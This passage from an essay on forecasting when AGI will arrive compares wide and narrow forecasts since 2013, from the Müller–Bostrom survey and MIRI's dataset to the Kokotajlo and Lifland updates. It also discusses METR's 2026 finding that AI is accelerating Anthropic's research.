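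MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass this test. Funders are less likely to, because spending tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two is hard. A movement's resources also have longer to grow. They report growth of 10% to 25% a year for the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good. At that rate, its resources would be about two to six times as large after eight years.

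They reach a different conclusion about work to improve the future if AI doesn't take over, such as preventing coups that use AI. This work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, which they think is more likely if AI arrives later, so they expect the work to have the most leverage if AI is at least ten years away. Greenblatt says he has the most sympathy for this counterargument, but he doubts both that leverage is higher in the late case and that a large share of people should do such work.

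The estimates depend on some very uncertain judgements. For example, MacAskill and Taylor value the future 55% to 90% more in the 2035 case than in the 2045 case, mainly because they expect authoritarian countries such as China to have more influence by 2045. Someone who disagrees about China could rank the two cases differently. But MacAskill and Taylor's distinction between people who can act now and people who mainly have money doesn't depend on China, and it makes Greenblatt's advice more convincing for a safety researcher than for a foundation.

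### Dividing the work

A community doesn't have to choose one date to prepare for. If each additional person or dollar does less good than the one before, it is better to divide the effort. Suppose that the benefit in each case grows with the logarithm of the resources that go into it, and that a given amount of work does k times as much good in the early case. The best share for the early case is then

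pk/(pk + 1 − p)

If k is 1, the share equals the probability of early arrival, which is 20% for Ord and 50% for Greenblatt. If k is 4, the share rises to 50% for Ord and 80% for Greenblatt. Ord's 50% is hedging as he defines it, since it is well above the 20% chance he gives to early arrival. Even with Greenblatt's probability and a k of 4, a fifth of the effort should go to the late case.

These shares apply to everyone's combined work. Ord doesn't think each person needs to prepare for every date. He would rather people specialise according to what they can do, so someone with an opportunity to influence policy now should take it, and someone well placed to build an institution over ten years should do that.

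What the next person should work on also depends on what others are already doing. Ord suspects that people working on AI risk put too much effort into preparing for AI to arrive early. A commenter on the essay disagreed, arguing that people in the field do too little to slow AI down and that much of their other research would come too late if AI arrived soon. Neither had measured how the work is divided.

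## How have the wide distributions fared since 2013?

More than thirteen years after Muehlhauser's essay, people still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the best AI systems already count as AGI. Ord mentions the article in *Broad Timelines* and uses a slightly stricter standard, but thinks the point is debatable. If AGI has to match people in virtually all domains, it does not exist yet. METR found in autumn 2026 that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training new models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

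The evidence so far is thirteen years without AGI. This counts heavily against anyone who was nearly certain in 2013 that AGI would arrive before 2026, but it barely distinguishes between the other forecasts. Applied to AGI from 2013, the formula 57/(57 + t) gave an 81% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2026. Someone who was sure of a date around 2045 gave this nearly 100%, so that forecast has done slightly better so far. Muehlhauser's two bounds, 2043 and 2113, are both still in the future, and no single arrival date could refute them because they concern how confident people should have been in 2013.

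### What other people expected in 2013

Bostrom's median of 2040 came from a questionnaire that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, or "never". The response rate was 31%.

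| Group | Replies | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI and its risks | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

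More than two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted. Attendees of the AGI conferences had the earliest median and sent 42% of all replies. The other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050, so the well-known median of 2040 depends heavily on who answered.

The survey's dates should also be somewhat early for AGI. The survey asked about machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person, which is easier than matching people in virtually all domains, and Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume no major disruption would slow science. They also left the "never" answers out of the medians. 4% of respondents answered "never" for the 50% date and 16.5% did for the 90% date, so including those answers would move the median for the 90% date later than 2075.

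The questionnaire began by asking which lines of research would contribute most. Cognitive science ranked first, at 48%. Only 40% of respondents chose neural networks and 36% chose large datasets, the two sources of most of the progress since then. About a third expected a major contribution from methods not yet known. These answers support MIRI's view that experts could not foresee how AGI would be developed, although people can sometimes guess a date correctly without knowing how it will happen.

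Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter also gathered a collection of public predictions for MIRI, which Armstrong and Sotala used for their paper. Grace's project, AI Impacts, later cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results and some other entries. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives two medians for the edited version, because people phrase predictions differently. A prediction of no AI by 2080 gives a year when AI is still less likely than not, while a prediction of AI by 2080 gives a year when it is more likely than not. The median was 2033 for the first kind of year and 2037 for the second.

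These predictions have a strong selection effect. Among people who made predictions from 2000 onwards, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts also found that surveys produced dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, probably because people with surprising views are more eager to publish them. The seven AI researchers in the collection who made predictions before 2000 had a median of 1988, so at least half of them predicted dates that passed decades ago without AGI.

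Robin Hanson's informal survey pointed to much later dates. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, Grace says the common answer of 5% implies a wait of about 200 years. But the 5% was a share of the remaining distance, so at a constant pace it would imply a wait of 400 years. An answer of 10% would imply 200 years.

Hanson's survey had the advantage that researchers were describing work they had seen for themselves. But turning their answers into a date requires an assumption about the future pace of progress, and the simplest one, that it would stay the same, now looks badly wrong. Respondents mostly said that progress in their area was not speeding up. AI research has since gained far more money and computing power, and AI now does some of the research itself. If AGI arrives in the next few decades, a forecaster who used the survey to settle confidently on the 2200s will have made a serious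 mistake, while one who used it only to put more probability on late dates in a wide distribution will have made a much smaller one.

### Scoring forecasts of a single event

Although AGI will arrive for the first time only once, we can still compare two forecasts of its date after the event. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened:

score = ln p(actual year)

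The score is never above zero, and higher is better. Forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probabilities they really believe. The difference between two forecasters' scores measures how much the outcome should shift someone's relative trust in them. If one gave the actual year ten times as much probability as the other, someone who had trusted them equally should now trust the first one ten times as much.

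The table shows the probability that each of three forecasts from 2013 gave to three possible arrival years. The first forecast gives a probability of 57/(57 + t) that AGI has not arrived after t years, so the probability of arrival in year t is about 57/(57 + t)². The second is a normal distribution centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of five years. The third is the result for all respondents in Müller and Bostrom's survey, assuming that the cumulative probability rises steadily between the stated dates.

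| Forecast | 2030 | 2045 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57/(57 + t) | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Normal, centred on 2045 | 0.09% | 8.0% | Practically zero |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2.2% | 1.1% | Not stated |

The wide forecast assigns about 12 times as much probability to AGI arriving in 2030 as the normal forecast does, but only about one-eleventh as much to 2045. Its log score would therefore be about 2.5 better than the normal forecast's if AGI arrives in 2030, and about 2.4 worse if it arrives in 2045.

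The normal forecast gives arrival in 2100 a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁸, so it would score −63 if AGI arrived that year, against −5.9 for the wide forecast. A forecaster would need about 24 successes as good as an arrival in 2045 to make up the difference. The normal forecast scores better only if AGI arrives between 2035 and 2056, which has a probability of about 16% under the wide forecast.

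This is a good argument against making a narrow forecast without strong evidence, but it doesn't show that the widest forecast is best. The survey respondents gave about twice as much probability to arrival in 2030 as the 57/(57 + t) model did, and 1.6 times as much to arrival in 2045. MIRI's authors had given expert opinion little weight, yet if AGI arrives in either year, the experts will have done better than this model based on ignorance, partly because the model gives 22% of its probability to waits of more than 200 years.

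### How far the forecasts have moved

In 2015 Muehlhauser looked at a chart of past predictions and thought the median date had moved later by about a year each year, so AGI was always predicted to be 10 to 50 years away. He suspected that people give answers in that range when they have no idea, because less than ten years seems too soon when nobody can see a path to the technology, and more than fifty seems overconfident.

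Forecasts no longer follow this pattern. Ord reproduces a chart of the average Metaculus forecast, in which the expected wait for AGI falls from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period. The predicted date therefore moved about 40 years earlier.

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have published unusually full records of how their forecasts have changed. Their group produced *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI advances very quickly. The table gives their median dates for AGI, taken from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The first two dates are rough conversions from the probability Kokotajlo gave to AGI by 2040.

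| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Not recorded |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035 |

Both men moved their forecasts earlier by decades, then later by a few years during 2025, and earlier again in 2026. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

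The largest recent change came in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which would certainly count as AGI, will arrive before 2028.

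Others have also moved their forecasts earlier but expect a longer wait. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel previously had a median of 2032 for AI that can learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Erdil, who worked with Sevilla on Laplace's rule, previously had a median of 2045 for the automation of all remote work. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert.

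Erdil's figures show that sorting people by their medians can be misleading. A 20% chance of AGI within about two years is high enough to justify urgent preparation, even though a median fourteen years away might suggest that there is plenty of time.

### Have the late tails shrunk too?

Medians are now much earlier than they were in 2013, but the late ends of many intervals have hardly changed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 2075 as the date by which AGI was 90% likely. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that AI as good as top experts was more than 25 years away, and Ord's interval ends in 2126.

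The intervals have become wider in relative terms. In 2013 the survey's 80% interval ran from about 9 to 62 years away, so its far end was about seven times as distant as its near end. For Kokotajlo in early 2026 the ratio was at least 25, and for Ord it is 33. The comparison is rough, because these are different people forecasting slightly different events and the survey's interval combines median answers. But it suggests the evidence since 2013 has made early dates much more plausible without ruling out late ones.

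Forecasts published between those dates were also wide. Ord reproduces leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, and every one has an 80% interval of at least 50 years. In surveys of thousands of AI researchers, the expected wait was about 30% shorter in 2023 than in 2022, but individual answers still varied enormously.

The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues is much more concentrated, at least at the near end. It puts roughly half the probability in a period of about fourteen months, so it can be tested soon. If one forecaster gives a 65% chance of AGI before 2028 and another gives 10%, the first will have given the outcome 6.5 times as much probability as the second if AGI arrives by then, and the second will have given it about 2.6 times as much as the first if it doesn't. Neither result would settle which forecaster has the better method, and the absence of AGI in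 2027 would be fairly weak evidence against expecting it in 2028 or 2029.

These changes of mind are some of the best evidence for the width that MIRI's authors recommended. If T is the arrival date, then a forecaster with consistent beliefs satisfies

Var(T) = E[Var(T | evidence)] + Var(E[T | evidence])

The last term measures how far the forecaster's average date is likely to move as evidence comes in. The initial uncertainty can't be smaller than that. Kokotajlo's median moved forty years in less than three years, from 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in November 2020. Anyone who considered such a change a realistic possibility could not consistently have held a narrow distribution beforehand. The same applies to the average forecast on Metaculus.

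There are two reasons not to conclude too much from this. Some of the movement may be overreaction, in which case the later forecasts were wrong and the earlier ones need not have been so wide. Most of the movement was also towards earlier dates, which suggests that many of the earlier medians were too late. A wide distribution centred on 2070 can still be a poor forecast, even if it is better than a narrow one with the same centre.

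The model based on ignorance has aged badly in another way. Its formula, 57/(57 + t), gave a median date of 2070 in 2013. Updated for the years since, it gives a median in the late 2090s as of 2026, while informed forecasters have moved their estimates decades earlier. The formula was a defensible summary for someone who knew only that AGI had not arrived, but it doesn't account for what AI systems have learned to do since.

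### Has taxiing begun?

Fallenstein and Mennen's "time to taxi" is the period before researchers can see clearly how much work remains until AGI. If researchers can see that now, the period is over, and forecasters should estimate the remaining work instead of using a distribution based on ignorance.

The strongest evidence that it is over comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that progress on the company's own index of AI capabilities had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further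 acceleration over the next year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this implies about the researchers. Growth in AI capabilities comes from using more computing power and from using it more efficiently. If overall growth has doubled without faster growth in computing power, efficiency has to be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so AI would have to be making the researchers

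2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as productive.

Cotra raises this to about 10 because the easiest discoveries are made first, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. If the acceleration keeps causing further acceleration, a simple extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. In the first row, "research taste" means skill at choosing which ideas to pursue.

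| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's record of how much research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's effect on research per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid 2028 |
| Their full model, made to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

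All these dates fall within about a year and a half, as we would expect if people could see how much work was left. But the methods are far from independent, because they rely on much the same information about one company and several assume that a recent trend will continue. When Lifland and colleagues also made their full model match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, its date became later.

The starting figure is uncertain too. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3 times. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 instead of 1.9. With Cotra's other assumptions, an acceleration of 1.4 would require researchers to be only about three times as productive, rather than ten, which leads to very different expectations about 2027.

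The result also surprised people who follow AI for a living. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress in November as much as METR's estimate implies. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was not surprised and thinks others should have listened to what the companies were already telling them. He may be right, but if researchers could see clearly how far off AGI is, one report should not have changed so many estimates by so much.

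People inside the company know more, but METR writes that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers are significantly uncertain about how to put the redacted evidence together. Measurement is also becoming more difficult as the systems improve. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that its models already do most of the tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that the capabilities that matter for AI research "are getting harder to measure".

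Researchers could know clearly what work is needed to automate AI research and still not know what work is needed for AGI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. The doubling of progress shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments has not held researchers back yet. Davidson thinks it could later, and always found that version of the objection the most plausible. Some better methods might also work only with larger training runs, so extra researchers, human or artificial, would have to wait for more chips.

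AGI has to do more than code, and it also has to be good at work that nobody can mark automatically. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and METR calls the link to broader ability uncertain. Before the assessment, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what METR time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

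Taxiing may therefore have begun for automated AI research, at least for people who can see inside the leading companies. It probably hasn't begun for AGI, because well-informed forecasters still disagree by more than a decade and the most detailed published estimates keep changing by years. If the forecasts for 2027 prove right, people may later say that the remaining distance was visible in late 2026. But Simon also thought he could see it in 1965, so people's confidence that they can see it now doesn't show that they can.

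### What Muehlhauser and MIRI came to think

Muehlhauser kept to wide ranges after leaving MIRI. In the 2015 review he proposed a more exact event to forecast than his earlier essays had used. A machine would have to match the median worker in 95% of the occupations that American statisticians list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He complained that forecasters rarely defined their target so precisely, which made it unclear how to combine their dates.

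His 70% interval of 10 to 120 years ran from 2025 to 2135. He was also confident that no such machine would exist within ten years, and he was right. He admitted that this forecast relied partly on his gut. He had considered which abilities AI still lacked and guessed how long each would take. For example, he noted that the most general AI system of the day could not beat every game for the Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s.

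The success counts somewhat in favor of Muehlhauser's forecast, since someone who expected AGI too soon would have failed the same test. But it tests only the near end of his interval, and a person who expected AGI in 2200 would have passed too. Muehlhauser thought surveys and hardware trends were only weak evidence that AGI would arrive this century, and he remained open to changing his own numbers.

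MIRI is now more confident than Muehlhauser was in 2013. He warned against confidence that even human-level AI would arrive before 2043, while MIRI would now be surprised if superintelligence were more than twenty years away (after about 2046). The statements don't contradict each other, because each depends on the evidence available when it was made, and the later one still allows for many different years. If "surprised" means a chance of about 10%, MIRI's view of late dates is close to Kokotajlo's in early 2026, when he gave a 10% chance to a wait of more than 25 years. Ord still gives a 10% chance to a wait of more than a century.
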